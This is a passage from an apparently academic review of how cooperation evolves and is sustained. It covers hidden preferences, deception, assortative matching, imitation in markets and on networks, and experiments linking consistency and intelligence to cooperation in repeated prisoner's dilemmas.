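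*Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) describes a third result, which Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya published in 2007. When preferences are hidden and players are matched at random, stable behaviour must be a symmetric Nash equilibrium. Any such equilibrium is stable if a player would lose by deviating from it alone. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma meets this condition.

Hidden altruism can still support cooperation in the short run. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) analyses a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which players know their own altruism but not their partner's. When a player loses more by cooperating with a defector (P − S) than they gain by defecting against a cooperator (T − R), the same population can have both a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium, and which one occurs depends on what players expect. The same condition also allows conditional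 cooperators. The model does not include selection, so it does not show that the altruists would survive.

### Occasional recognition and deception

Conditional cooperators can destabilise defection even if they rarely recognise each other. Suppose a few of them live among defectors and cooperate only when they recognise each other. They earn 4.5 instead of 1 in those encounters, and the same as everyone else in all others.

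But players have to recognize each other's preferences reliably. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) showed that if signals about a partner's preferences are almost uninformative, every equilibrium in which a player would lose by switching strategies remains stable, however often players receive the signals. If a signal is right only 55% of the time, a rare conditional cooperator who trusts it will cooperate with 45% of the defectors it meets, earning 0 from each instead of 1.

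Protecting cooperation requires more frequent recognition than starting it does. Suppose conditional cooperators cooperate unless they recognise a selfish partner, which happens with probability p. A rare selfish player earns 1 when they recognise it and 5 otherwise, so it does worse than the cooperators if

$$p + 5(1-p) < 4.5, \quad \text{that is, if } p > 12.5\%.$$

With R = 4.1, p would have to exceed 22.5%.

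Selfish players also have a reason to pretend to be altruists. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) therefore lets the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. Players with greater cognitive ability can sometimes deceive less able partners about what they want and intend to do, but the extra ability reduces their payoff. In encounters without deception, players see each other's preferences.

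Heller and Mohlin proved that, in almost all games, only outcomes with the highest total payoff can be stable. In games where players can punish a deviator, such an outcome is stable only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. They calculate this cost by dividing the payoff lost to extra ability by the probability of deceiving the least able players, then taking the lowest value over all levels of ability.

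In the prisoner's dilemma with R = 4.5, a player who exploits a cooperator gains 0.5. If deceiving half of all partners costs 0.3, the effective cost is 0.6, which exceeds the gain, so cooperation can be stable. If it costs only 0.2, the effective cost is 0.4. Deceivers then average 4.55 among cooperators who earn 4.5, so they can invade. Defection isn't stable either, because players with equal ability still recognise each other and can gain by cooperating. The population therefore has no stable outcome. As in Heller's earlier model of observed foresight, cooperation depends on deception being costly enough.

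### Meeting players with the same preferences

Cooperation can also survive without recognition if players tend to meet others who share their preferences. Alger and Weibull measure this tendency with an index of assortativity, σ, which is the probability that a member of a very rare type meets another member of that type. It is 0 under random matching and 1 if players meet only their own type.

Alger and Weibull found that selection favours players who maximise

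$$(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x), \qquad \kappa = \sigma.$$

Here π(x, y) is what a player earns by choosing x when its partner chooses y, and π(x, x) is what it would earn if its partner also chose x. Such a player gives some weight to its own payoff and some weight, κ, to what it would earn if everyone acted as it does. Alger and Weibull call κ the degree of morality. Under random matching κ is zero, which agrees with the earlier results on hidden preferences.

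In the example with R = 4.5, a rare defector among cooperators meets another defector with probability σ and earns σ + 5(1 − σ). This is less than the 4.5 a cooperator earns if σ is above 12.5%. The threshold is the same as for recognition because meeting another defector reduces a defector's payoff just as being recognised does. A rare cooperator among defectors earns 4.5σ, which is more than the 1 a defector earns if σ is above 22.2%. The population therefore defects if σ is below 12.5% and cooperates if it is above 22.2%. Between these values, either outcome can last.

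Alger and Weibull calculate σ for several kinds of relationship. It is 1/2 for full siblings who inherit their preferences from their parents, and 1/4 for half-siblings, so both kinds of sibling would cooperate in this game. If each full sibling instead has a 40% chance of adopting the preferences of a random adult, σ falls to 0.18 and either outcome is possible. For business partners who learned their values at school, σ is the probability that a graduate teams up with a former schoolmate.

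Assortative matching also works in the donation game, where recognising altruists did not help. Both thresholds then equal 1/r, so full siblings cooperate if r is above 2. This is the biologist William Hamilton's rule for helping relatives.

Population structure therefore matters much more when preferences are hidden than it did in Salahshour and Couzin's simulations. In *Evolution of preferences in structured populations*, Alger, Weibull and Lehmann studied small groups connected by limited migration and sometimes by conflict. Even with hidden preferences, selection favoured a mixture of self-interest and concern for what would happen if others acted the same way.

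## Knowing what others earn

Players who can see each other's preferences find it easier to cooperate. Seeing each other's earnings is less clearly useful. It lets players copy whoever earns most, which can sustain cooperation on a lattice. In other settings, though, the highest earner is usually the one who cooperates least.

### Copying a competitor

In a simple example, two firms sell the same product and have no costs. The price is 120 minus their total output, so cooperating means holding back output to keep the price high. Their joint profit is highest at a total output of 60. But the best reply to a rival's output q is (120 − q)/2, so two best-responding firms end up producing 40 each, or 80 in total. The table shows what happens if firm A then raises its output by mistake and the firms copy whichever of them earned more.

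| | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 30 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Best replies | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| A makes a mistake | 50 | 40 | 30 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| B copies A | 50 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A makes another mistake | 60 | 50 | 10 | 600 | 500 |
| B copies A | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's first mistake lowers its profit from 1,600 to 1,500, so a best-responding firm would go back to producing 40. But the mistake lowers B's profit even more, so B sees A earning more and copies A's output. Both firms sell at the same price, so the firm that sells more earns more as long as the price is above zero. A mistake in the other direction never spreads, because the firm that cuts its output earns less than its rival.

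The economist Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that this happens in markets with any number of firms. If firms copy the most profitable output and make rare mistakes, the only stochastically stable outcome is the one that perfect competition would produce, which in the example is a total output of 120. One mistake is enough to start a move to this outcome from any other common output, but leaving it takes more than one. Customers benefit from the competitive outcome, so few people outside the two firms would want to promote cooperation between them.

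Firms might stop imitating if it earns them nothing. Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025), in *Evolving Rules*, let firms switch between imitation and best response as well as change their output. A firm considers only rules that are already in use, and it may adopt the one with the highest average profit since its user took it up. All firms end up with the same rule, which can be either one. If mistakes in choosing a rule are rarer than mistakes in choosing an output, two outcomes are stochastically stable. Either all firms imitate and produce the competitive output, or all use best response and produce less.

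Surprisingly, best response survives even though imitators earn more when the two rules meet. Suppose both firms in the example have been imitating at 60 each and earning nothing, and one switches to best response by mistake. It cuts its output to 30, the price rises to 30, and it earns 900 while the imitator earns 1,800. But if the imitator had already earned nothing for two rounds, its average over the three rounds is only 600. That is less than the 900 earned by best response, so the imitator may adopt that rule.

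If the two kinds of mistakes are equally common, imitators can also settle at many other outputs. With three or more firms, these may include the fully cooperative one. Ding and colleagues also report that people in market experiments use both rules, and that the information they receive affects which rule is more common.

### Why fixed neighbours can reverse the effect

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, point out that Vega-Redondo's rule is equivalent to the one Nowak and May used on their lattice. The results differ because of whom players compare themselves with. In the market, a firm that expands takes profit from the same rival that then compares earnings with it. On a lattice, neighbours have partners of their own, so a cooperator with many cooperating partners can earn more than the defector next to it.

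Market firms would also behave differently if they looked at other markets. Suppose there are many separate pairs of firms like the one above. A firm earning 1,600 would copy firms elsewhere that earn 1,800 by producing 30 each, rather than a firm that earns 1,500 by producing 50. Cooperation could still break down, because a firm that produces 45 while its rival produces 30 earns 2,025, and other firms would copy it too.

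José Apesteguia and colleagues used a market experiment to test whom people compare themselves with. As Grujić and Lenaerts describe it, people imitated when they knew what their competitors had earned, rather than what people outside their market had earned, and they imitated more strongly when the gap in earnings was large. Comparison with competitors is the kind that harms cooperation.

### Update rules that ignore neighbours' earnings

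In 2015, Giulio Cimini and Angel Sánchez asked under which update rules a network's structure affects cooperation. They simulated prisoner's dilemmas with T between 1 and 2 and S between −1 and 0. Each player started with a random probability of cooperating and, under most rules, revised it every ten rounds.

The researchers used a lattice, a random network and a scale-free network, each with 1,000 players who had ten neighbours on average. They also used two real networks, one of 1,133 email users at a university in Tarragona and one of 10,679 users of an encryption program. For comparison, they simulated a well-mixed population by changing everyone's links after each round.

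Four of the seven rules involve comparing payoffs: proportional imitation, the Fermi rule, unconditional imitation and a version of death–birth updating. Under these rules, the final level of cooperation depended heavily on the network. With unconditional imitation or death–birth updating, for example, cooperation survived on all the fixed networks but not in the well-mixed population.

Under the other three rules, players ignored what their neighbours earned. They copied a random neighbour, moved in small steps towards the best response, or learned from their own payoffs. None of these rules produced network reciprocity, but the levels of cooperation differed between them, as the table shows for T = 1.5 and S = −0.5.

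| Rule | Final cooperation on every network |
|---|---|
| Copy a random neighbour | About 50% on average, as at the start |
| Best response in small steps | None |
| Learning, aspiration between P and R | About 30% to 40% |
| Learning, aspiration between R and T | About 50% |

In the learning rule, each player has an aspiration level, the payoff per neighbour that it regards as satisfactory. Earning more than this makes a player more likely to repeat its move, and earning less makes it more likely to change. When players could adjust their aspirations, these settled between P and R, where cooperation was 30% to 40%. Ignoring neighbours' earnings therefore doesn't determine how much people cooperate, but it seems to remove the influence of the network.

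### What people do on lattices and networks

Large-scale experiments began to test these ideas with people in 2010. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) had 400 students play in groups of 16 on a small four-neighbour lattice with opposite edges joined. Scaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, the payoffs were T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. In 15 groups, people kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds, while in the other ten, everyone moved to a random position each round. Cooperation started at about 70% under both arrangements and then declined, with no significant difference between them.

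The students could see what their neighbours earned, so the researchers could measure how the students used this information. At first, 62% of choices matched unconditional imitation, but with only two moves, a random choice would match half the time. In the model that Traulsen and colleagues fitted to the data, 76% of choices were random at the start and 24% were imitation. The random share fell to about 30% by the end.

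They also fitted a version of the Fermi rule in which a player looks at the most successful neighbour who made the opposite move. The intensity of selection was 1.2 with payoffs in euros, so about 65% of the time a person would copy a neighbour who had earned 50 cents more. With payoffs rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, this is a noise level K of about 4. The lattice models described earlier had the most cooperation when K was 0.3 or lower.

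People also changed their moves when they had nobody to copy. Defectors whose neighbours had all defected switched to cooperation 25% of the time. Cooperators whose neighbours had all cooperated switched to defection 28% of the time, although this happened in only 45 cases. This much spontaneous switching breaks up clusters, and simulations that included it produced nearly the same level of cooperation whether neighbours were fixed or changing.

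Sixteen people may be too few for clusters to form, so Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, put 169 students on a single 13 by 13 lattice, each with eight neighbours. The game was close to Nowak and May's, with T = 1.43 and S = 0. The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with neighbours who changed every round, and 58 with a new set of fixed neighbours.

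Cooperation began above 50% and fell to about 20% over roughly the first 25 rounds. It stayed near 20% while neighbours kept changing. When neighbours were fixed again, it rose to 32% and then fell back. Simulated players who used unconditional imitation on the same lattice ended up with either no cooperation or almost full cooperation.

More than 70% of the students' moves matched unconditional imitation. But when Grujić and colleagues randomly rearranged the students on the lattice, keeping each one's sequence of moves, they found about as many matches. In a questionnaire afterwards, no student said they had copied the most successful neighbour. According to Cimini and Sánchez, unconditional imitation is the only copying rule that experiments have not fully excluded, and it fits only if about 30% of moves are mistakes.

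*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested whether hubs (people with many neighbours) increase cooperation. It used the same payoffs with 1,229 high-school students, 625 on a four-neighbour lattice and 604 on a network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Cooperation followed almost the same path on both, falling quickly from about 60% to 40% and then slowly to about 30% over 51 rounds, although models of copying predict much more cooperation on the second network. In a second stage, where neighbours changed every round, cooperation was also about that low from the start.

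The screens showed each neighbour's earnings per link. The number of neighbours who had cooperated predicted a student's next move, but the largest difference in earnings that the student could see did not.

### Cooperation that depends on one's own last move

Economists already knew that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more to a group when others do. Grujić and colleagues found that on a lattice, how people respond to their neighbours depends on what they themselves have just done. People who had cooperated were more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had, and the chance was above 50% when three or more had. People who had defected were unlikely to cooperate next, and slightly less likely when more neighbours had cooperated. The researchers called this "moody" conditional cooperation.

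Some of this pattern could arise because some people defect habitually, so someone who has just defected is more likely to defect again. To check this, the researchers set aside those who nearly always made the same move, and the pattern remained among the rest. These conditional cooperators made up 125 of the 169 students in the first stage and 91 in the last, while the number who always defected rose from 15 to 33. In the last stage, the different types earned about the same, so students had little reason to change type.

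A calculation shows why the network hardly affects how often such people cooperate. Let x be the share of a person's neighbours who cooperated in the last round. Suppose that people who cooperated in that round do so again with probability 0.4 + 0.4x, and people who defected cooperate with probability 0.2. If 60% cooperate at first and cooperators are not clustered, then 46% cooperate in the next round, 38% in the one after, and eventually 29%. The assumed probabilities are only illustrative, but the calculated decline resembles those in the experiments, and it does not depend on the number of neighbours.

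Clustering would make only a small difference. If cooperators' neighbours were 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate than defectors' neighbours, the final level would rise from 29% to 32%. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) similarly found, through mathematics and simulations, that when players respond only to their neighbours' moves, cooperation falls to a low level that depends on how many players of each type there are, not on the network.

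People may respond this way out of reciprocity, which also sustained cooperation among planners on a network. Unlike those planners, the students had to make the same move towards everyone, so they could not punish one defector without also defecting against their cooperative neighbours. When neighbours changed every round, conditional cooperators no longer rewarded cooperation. If anything, they were less likely to cooperate after seeing more of it. This supports reciprocity as an explanation, since it makes little sense to reward people who are about to leave.

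Learning from one's own payoffs could also produce the moody pattern. Suppose a person in this game has an aspiration level of 0.5 per neighbour and tends to repeat a move that meets it. Cooperating meets it if more than half the neighbours cooperated, and defecting meets it if more than 35% did. More cooperation among neighbours therefore encourages both cooperators and defectors to repeat their last move. But such a person would not behave differently just because their neighbours were about to change, so this kind of learning can't explain everything the students did.

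### When the benefit exceeds the number of neighbours

By 2014, fixed networks did not seem to help people cooperate. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) argued in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* that most experiments had used games in which theory did not predict cooperation anyway. They tested the rule, derived from models of copying, that cooperation requires r to exceed the number of neighbours.

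In their first experiment, 109 students at Yale played a donation game in small groups arranged in rings. Everyone had two neighbours, and r was 6. Over 50 rounds, cooperation stayed high when players kept the same neighbours and declined when they changed places every round.

The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online for games of 15 rounds. The researchers tried every combination of two, four or six neighbours with an r of 2, 4 or 6. When r was greater than the number of neighbours, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game. When r was lower, cooperation kept falling, and it did no better when the two were equal, as the rule predicts. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for r itself, which was higher in the games where cooperation levelled off. When people's neighbours changed every round, cooperation declined even when r was greater than the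 number of neighbours.

Clusters of cooperators formed only when r exceeded the number of neighbours. In those games, defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. People surrounded by cooperators also experimented less, switching to defection 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% in the other games.

To compare earlier experiments that did not use a donation game, Rand and colleagues used a general formula:

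$$r^* = \frac{T + R - P - S}{T + P - R - S}.$$

In a donation game, this equals r. The table applies it to experiments in which people had fixed neighbours.

| Experiment | r or r* | Neighbours | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | Fell from 70% |
| Grujić and colleagues | 5.67 | 8 | Fell to about 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 5.67 | 4 | Fell to about 30% |
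| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, unequal links | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | Fell to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | 6 | 2 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 4 or 6 | 2 | Levelled off |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 6 | 4 | Levelled off |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 5 | 4 | Fell to 30–40% |

The first two failures fit the rule, but the two networks used by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues do not. Rand and colleagues reply that each of these networks was run only once, and that high-school students may experiment more than adults. Grujić and Lenaerts then designed a new test to meet the condition, with nine groups of 16 people, mostly university students, playing for 50 rounds. Cooperation still fell from about 50% to around 30% within ten rounds, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators.

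This test was less favourable to cooperation than it looks. When people sometimes switch at random, r has to exceed the number of neighbours by some margin. Rand and colleagues calculated that if people switch at random 5.1% of the time, as in their own successful games, r must be above 3.35 with two neighbours and above 4.99 with four. Grujić and Lenaerts used four neighbours and r = 5, so slightly more random switching would have raised the threshold above their r. In the 2012 experiment, r was only a little further above the threshold. Comparing r with the number of neighbours is probably a useful guide when r is well above that number, but not when the two are close.

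### Does the condition require copying?

People seem to copy very imprecisely, so it is odd that a rule derived from copying predicts what they do. Rand and colleagues suggest another reason why it might. A cooperator with k neighbours, one of whom cooperates, earns r − k. If r is greater than k, this is more than the 0 everyone earns when nobody cooperates. One cooperating neighbour is then enough for a conditional cooperator who is willing to continue as long as they don't lose by it.

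In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, Ezaki and Masuda (2017) showed that players who learn from their own payoffs can produce the same result. Their simulated players were arranged in a ring and used an aspiration rule like the one Cimini and Sánchez tested. With two neighbours and r = 6, players cooperated more when their neighbours were fixed than when they changed every round. With r = 2, fixing the neighbours made little difference. The advantage of fixed neighbours also shrank as the number of neighbours grew.

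The payoffs explain why. These players had an aspiration level of 1 per neighbour. If one of a cooperator's two neighbours cooperates and r is 6, the cooperator earns 6 − 2 = 4, or 2 per neighbour, so it becomes more likely to cooperate again. If r is 2, it earns nothing and becomes more likely to defect. Two cooperators can therefore keep each other satisfied when r is 6, as long as they remain neighbours, but not when r is 2.

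Network reciprocity can thus occur without any information about neighbours' earnings, which limits Cimini and Sánchez's conclusion. Their main example (T = 1.5, S = −0.5) is a donation game with r = 3, and players on their artificial networks had ten neighbours on average, so they were unlikely to find network reciprocity there.

Conditional cooperation explains why cooperation was low and similar in the three early experiments. It can explain the stable cooperation in 2014 only if people's willingness to keep cooperating also depends on what they earn by it. People switched to defection much less often when r was high, which suggests that it does.

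### Showing people what others earn

In the 2014 experiments, everyone could see their neighbours' earnings, so they cannot show whether the information helped. Grujić and Lenaerts tested this by letting 80 people in five groups see both the moves and the earnings of their neighbours, while 64 people in the other four groups saw only the moves.

When the researchers compared people's average cooperation, they found no significant difference between the two conditions. When they compared individual decisions and allowed for the round number, they found less cooperation among those who could see others' earnings. Their estimates imply that about 33% of these people cooperated in round 25, compared with 40% of the others. This analysis treats all 50 decisions by one person as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. People who saw that a neighbour had earned more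 were more likely to switch to that neighbour's move, especially if the gap was large. Defectors earned more on average, so this copying tended to spread defection.

An earlier experiment by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel found no such effect. It compared people who saw each neighbour's earnings with people who saw only the average earnings of cooperators and of defectors around them. As Grujić and Lenaerts note, both groups could tell which move had earned more, so the experiment could not show what happens when people lack this information.

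People also differ in whether they want to know what others earn. In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015) had 200 people play several games in groups of five. Before each decision, people could pay a small amount to see up to four pieces of information about the previous round. Most people consistently chose to see either the moves of all four other members or the moves and earnings of two of them.

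A month later, the researchers put 160 of these people into new groups according to what they had looked at. Sixteen groups were made up of people who had looked at moves, eight of people who had looked at success, and eight were mixed. The groups then played 20 rounds of a game in which cooperating helped the rest of the group but lowered the cooperator's own payoff.

The groups that looked at moves cooperated considerably more than those that looked at success, and they earned more as a result. The mixed groups were in between. In the first round, before anyone had information to act on, both kinds of people cooperated about equally, at 36% and 35%, so people who look at success are probably not just more selfish to begin with.

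The difference probably came from how people responded to the information. Those who saw earnings tended to switch when the opposite move had earned more, whether they had cooperated or defected. Since defection usually earned more, this led them away from cooperation. Those who saw only moves behaved like the moody conditional cooperators on lattices. After cooperating, they were more likely to continue if more of the others had cooperated. After defecting, they switched to cooperation 35% of the time, regardless of what the others had done. When van den Berg and colleagues simulated groups that followed simplified versions of these two patterns, the groups that looked at moves again cooperated more.

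All five members of a group played together in one game, as firms in a market do, so a successful defector always earned at the expense of the people watching. The experiment doesn't show that attention to success would have the same effect on a network where cooperators can form clusters and earn more than defectors.

Even information about one's own payoffs can reduce cooperation. In *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017) had people interact in a competitive setting, and those who had this information became less cooperative in the long run. People first relied on naive rules of thumb and later replaced them with better adapted ones. This result contradicts models of both rational players and simple learners, which, according to Huck and colleagues, agree that knowing the payoffs should never make cooperation less likely to emerge.

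## Repeated games among more rational and more intelligent people

Unlike people in the network experiments, people who play in pairs can punish a defector without hurting anyone else. Experiments with pairs provide the most direct evidence that more rational people cooperate more. *Rationality and Cooperation* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos, 2026) measured how consistently 256 people made choices, then had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with others of similar consistency. By the later matches, the most consistent quarter cooperated nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for everyone else.

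### How the researchers measured consistency

Each person made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts. Only one account would count, with equal odds for each. The rate of exchange between the accounts changed from one choice to the next. In one round, for example, a person might choose 200 points in account A, 100 points in account B, or any mixture on the straight line between those two options.

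Suppose someone with these options chooses 40 points in A and 80 in B. Since the accounts are equally likely to count, 80 in A and 40 in B would be just as good and would use only 80% of the budget, so the original choice wasted a fifth of it. With the whole budget, the person could have had 100 in A and 50 in B. Choices can also contradict each other. Someone might choose one mixture when a second would have used less of the budget, and later choose the second when the first would have used less.

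The researchers calculated how far they would have to shrink a person's budgets to remove all such inconsistencies. The index is 1 for perfect consistency and 0.8 for the choice above. The median score was 0.91, with a quarter of people below 0.74 and a quarter above 0.975. A high score means that someone has a stable ranking of outcomes and acts on it. The index doesn't measure how selfish people are or how well they predict others.

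In each of eight sessions, the researchers ranked the participants by this index and divided them into four groups of eight, without telling them how the groups were formed. Everyone then played 30 matches within their own group. After each round, a match had a 75% chance of continuing with the same partner. The 30 matches lasted 98 rounds, or about 3.3 each.

### Why rational players could cooperate

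In each round, two cooperators earned 48 units each and two defectors earned 25. If only one player cooperated, that player earned 12 and the defector earned 50. (Scaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, the payoffs are T = 1.09 and S = −0.57.) In a single round, a rational player would defect.

Now suppose that the partner uses grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for good. Defecting gains 2 units now but loses 23 in every later round. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperating is better when

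$$2 < 23\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, if } \delta > 0.08.$$

Above this threshold, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the repeated game. But Always Defect, the strategy of defecting in every round, is still the best reply to itself. With δ = 0.75, the expected earnings over a whole match are as follows.

| | Conditional cooperator | Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperator** | 192 | 87 |
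| **Always Defect** | 125 | 100 |

Here a conditional cooperator can use either grim trigger or tit-for-tat. The choice between strategies is a stag hunt, even though each round is a prisoner's dilemma. Conditional cooperation is risk-dominant if its row has the higher total, which for any δ means

$$\frac{23}{1-\delta} > 38, \quad \text{that is, if } \delta > 0.39.$$

The actual chance of 0.75 is far above both thresholds. A player who expects more than about 16% of partners to be conditional cooperators earns more by cooperating conditionally too.

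In the first round of the session, consistency did not significantly predict who would cooperate. The most consistent groups then learned to open new matches with cooperation increasingly often, while the others stayed near their initial level. Over the whole session, the most consistent people's cooperation rate was 21 percentage points higher than the others', and they earned about 5 more units per round.

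The most consistent quarter of players cooperated distinctly more than the rest, but cooperation did not rise steadily with consistency, even though the index varied most among the other three quarters. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues planned to compare the top quarter with the rest before running the experiment, so they did not choose this split to fit the results. Still, the experiment suggests a benefit from near-perfect consistency more than a gradual benefit as consistency increases.

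### Two kinds of error

The proposed explanation for why people who divide points consistently would be better at cooperating relies on a distinction that Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) draw in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. Like Neyman, they treat a strategy as a simple machine with internal states. Tit-for-tat, for example, has two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

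A player makes an action error, or slip, when they are in the right state but make the wrong move, for example by defecting through inattention. They make a transition error, or tracking error, when they misread or forget what their partner did and enter the wrong state. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues propose that consistent people make fewer slips and intelligent people make fewer tracking errors.

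To estimate these errors, the researchers divided each person's matches into blocks of five. For each block, they found which of four strategies, and what error rates, best explained the person's moves: Always Defect, Always Cooperate, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. In the second half of the session, the top quarter made errors in 2.4% of rounds and the others in 8.5%. Always Defect was the best-fitting strategy for about 15% of the top quarter's blocks, compared with 40% of the others'.

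Slips harm cooperation because conditional cooperators retaliate. Suppose that two players use tit-for-tat and each slips with probability ε. The chance that a given player cooperates in round t is

$$\frac{1+(1-2\varepsilon)^t}{2}.$$

By the fourth round, this chance is 91% at the top quarter's slip rate and 74% at the others'. The table shows what happens if players choose only between tit-for-tat and Always Defect, and everyone slips equally often. Earnings are for a whole match.

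| Slip rate | Tit-for-tat against itself | Always Defect against tit-for-tat | Share of tit-for-tat needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 192 | 125 | 16% |
| 2.4% | 181 | 127 | 19% |
| 8.5% | 164 | 131 | 28% |
| 15% | 154 | 135 | 38% |

The last column gives the tipping point when players switch to best replies a few at a time, so fewer starting mixtures lead to tit-for-tat when slips are more frequent.

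Proto and colleagues found the same tendency in a model that also includes grim trigger. When they raised the tracking-error rate from near zero to 25%, the set of starting mixtures that led to Always Defect grew steadily. The set that led to tit-for-tat went from the largest of the three to the smallest. Grim trigger also gained relative to tit-for-tat because it never forgives.

This can explain only part of the gap between the groups. In the first half of the session, people outside the top quarter slipped in 12.5% of rounds, which implies a tipping point of about a third. Roughly half of their strategies were already conditionally cooperative, so on average these groups should have moved towards cooperation, but Always Defect remained as common as before. Some groups may have started below the tipping point, or people may have misjudged how many of their partners would cooperate.

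The two errors are also hard to tell apart. A tit-for-tat player who loses track makes one wrong move and then recovers, just as after a slip. Always Defect has only one state, so any departure from it counts as a slip. The less consistent groups used Always Defect more often, so the method counts more of their errors as slips.

### Intelligence has a similar effect

The experiment on consistency followed the design of earlier experiments on intelligence. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) divided people by their scores on Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. The payoffs and the chance of continuing were the same as above. Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but the high scorers' rate rose to between 80% and 90%, while the low scorers' stayed at about 40%.

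Low scorers defected more often than high scorers after a round of mutual cooperation, which gained them 2 units immediately but put later cooperation at risk. When the researchers used a stag hunt, both groups soon began cooperating and kept doing so. In that game, a player who abandons mutual cooperation immediately loses 23 units, so there is no short-term temptation to defect.

Cooperation was low in both groups when they played the original prisoner's dilemma with only a 50% chance of continuing, except in one session of high scorers. Cooperation is still risk-dominant at this continuation probability, but the tipping point rises from 16% to 38%. Risk dominance therefore does not guarantee cooperation, even among able players.

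The experiment published in 2022 repeated the comparison with new participants in Heidelberg and estimated their errors. The table shows the results alongside those for consistency, averaged over whole sessions.

| | Slips | Tracking errors | Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less consistent three-quarters | 10.5% | 3.8% | 40% |
| Most consistent quarter | 5.5% | 2.2% | 18% |
| Lower intelligence scores | 7.1% | 2.7% | 29% |
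| Higher intelligence scores | 2.8% | 1.5% | 6% |

Consistency and intelligence are each associated with fewer slips and fewer tracking errors. For both traits, the gap in slips is about three times the gap in tracking errors, in percentage points. If consistency prevented slips and intelligence prevented tracking errors, the two comparisons should look different.

Some evidence favours the distinction. In the second half of the sessions, the consistency groups differed by 6 points in slips and the intelligence groups by only about 2, while both pairs of groups differed by about 2 points in tracking errors. Proto and colleagues also found a statistically stronger link between intelligence and tracking errors than between intelligence and slips. But Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues measured Raven scores and report no comparison of errors or later cooperation among people with equal scores.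 Consistency and intelligence were only mildly correlated in their experiment, so they are not the same trait, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the extra cooperation comes from consistency alone.

### Better players or better partners

Sorting people by a trait also changes who their partners are. A consistent person in the top group plays only with other consistent people, and might cooperate more because those partners are reliable. Proto and colleagues could examine this effect because they placed 108 people in groups sorted by intelligence and another 106 in mixed groups.

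During the first 20 matches, low scorers in their own groups cooperated 22 percentage points less than people in mixed groups, while high scorers in their own groups cooperated 10 points more. When low scorers played in mixed groups, their slip rate was 4.2% instead of 7.1%, and Always Defect fitted 13% of their blocks instead of 29%. These differences equal about two-thirds of the gap between the low-scoring and high-scoring groups on each measure.

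This finding also complicates the argument that errors cause defection. If the same kind of person makes fewer errors among cooperative partners, cooperation may also reduce errors, since repeating the same move against a partner who always cooperates takes little attention. The low error rate in the most consistent groups could therefore be partly a result of their cooperation. The experiment on consistency had no mixed groups, so it can't separate these effects.

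After a partner defected against them, high scorers in mixed groups were less likely to cooperate in the next round than high scorers who played only among themselves. Even so, average earnings were higher in mixed groups than in sorted ones, because low scorers gained more than high scorers lost.

People in these experiments did not know their partners' scores. When Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues revealed them in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when those partners were less able. Knowing more about a partner can therefore undermine cooperation that the players could otherwise have sustained.

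The researchers also did not assign traits at random, as they could assign payoffs or partners. People who score highly on either test may differ in other ways that affect how they play, such as how seriously they take the tasks. The experiments show what happens when people with a certain trait play together, but not what would happen if training strengthened that trait in the same people.

The groups were also very unlike an evolving population. In the consistency experiment, each person repeatedly met the same seven partners, without knowing which one they were facing. The group was so small that a few early cooperators could influence everyone. Participants learned during a single session, but the makeup of the group did not shift toward high earners. The results can show which strategies people learn, but not whether consistency itself would spread.

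### When abler people cooperate less

Kawamura and Tse (2021), in *Intelligence promotes cooperation in long-term interaction*, tested whether more intelligent people cooperate however likely the game is to continue, as they would if they simply liked cooperating. The experiment took place in Osaka with 172 people in groups of four. In each round, people decided whether to contribute 10 points to a pool. The pool doubled in value and the group shared it equally, so each contribution returned 5 points to every member, including the contributor.

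Each player earned 20 points if all four contributed and 10 if nobody did. With grim trigger, contributing is an equilibrium if the chance of another round is above one-third. The researchers used chances of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, so contributing was always an equilibrium.

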